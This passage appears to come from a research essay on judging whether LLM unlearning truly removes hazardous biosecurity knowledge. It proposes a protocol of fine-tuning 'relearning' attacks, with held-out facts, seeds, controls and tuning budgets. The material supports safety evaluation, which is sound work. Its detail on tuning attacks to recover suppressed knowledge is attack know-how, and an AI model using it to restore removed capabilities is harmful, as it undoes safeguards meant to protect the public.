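*Leak@k* (2025) gives another example. Its biosecurity questions had a fifth choice, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", which the original model picked 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. The paper takes the NPO result as a sign that the knowledge is gone, but a model that only suppressed it could also prefer that choice. The NPO model also often wrote gibberish, which its choices alone would not reveal. Similarly, the judged answers in the six-checkpoint study revealed unsound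 reasoning behind correct choices.

Experimenters can find such differences by counting the questions that both models, only one model, or neither model answers correctly. Two runs of the same method with different seeds would show how much disagreement to expect by chance. Experimenters can also compare the average probability each model assigns to the correct answer in each subject, since these probabilities can differ even when both models get the same questions right.

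### A protocol for a fair comparison

A comparison that guards against all of these errors could go as follows:

1. Hold out a random group of facts from the attack, as Deeb and Roger did, but keep related facts together. Search the attack text for the held-out answers. Test each held-out fact in several phrasings, by multiple choice and by cloze. If two models end near 40% accuracy, a five-point gap equals two standard errors only with about 770 questions, far more than the 157 in their test.
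2. Run each unlearning method with at least three seeds and save checkpoints along the way. Choose the matched pairs before attacking anything, using forget scores by subject, general utility and accuracy on neighbouring subjects.
3. Attack a control that never learned the held-out facts. In small models this can be an oracle. For a large model, experimenters can add facts that are newer than its training data, attack with half of them and test on the rest. Any rise on those shows what the attack teaches or makes easier to guess.
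4. Tune the attack separately for each model, with the same number of trials. Vary the learning rate, the optimiser, the wording of the text, and whether the attack uses LoRA or changes all the weights. Choose the best setting on a third group of facts, because choosing it on the held-out group would exaggerate the recovery. Then repeat that setting with new seeds, and report the worst run as well as the spread.
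5. Measure utility throughout the attack and discard any result below a minimum that is the same for every model. Fine-tune each model on a harmless new subject as well, to check that it can still learn.
6. Publish the whole recovery curve for each model next to the control's, with the number of steps needed to reach several fixed levels of accuracy.

Tuning the attacks takes the most compute. Two methods with three seeds each and 40 trials per model make 240 attacks. If every attack took 17 hours on two processors, as the longest ones on the filtered models did, the search would use about 8,000 processor-hours. Experimenters could instead search with attacks of a few hundred steps and run only the best settings at full length. The full-length runs would also need to include some settings that start slowly, because a short search would miss attacks that succeed late.
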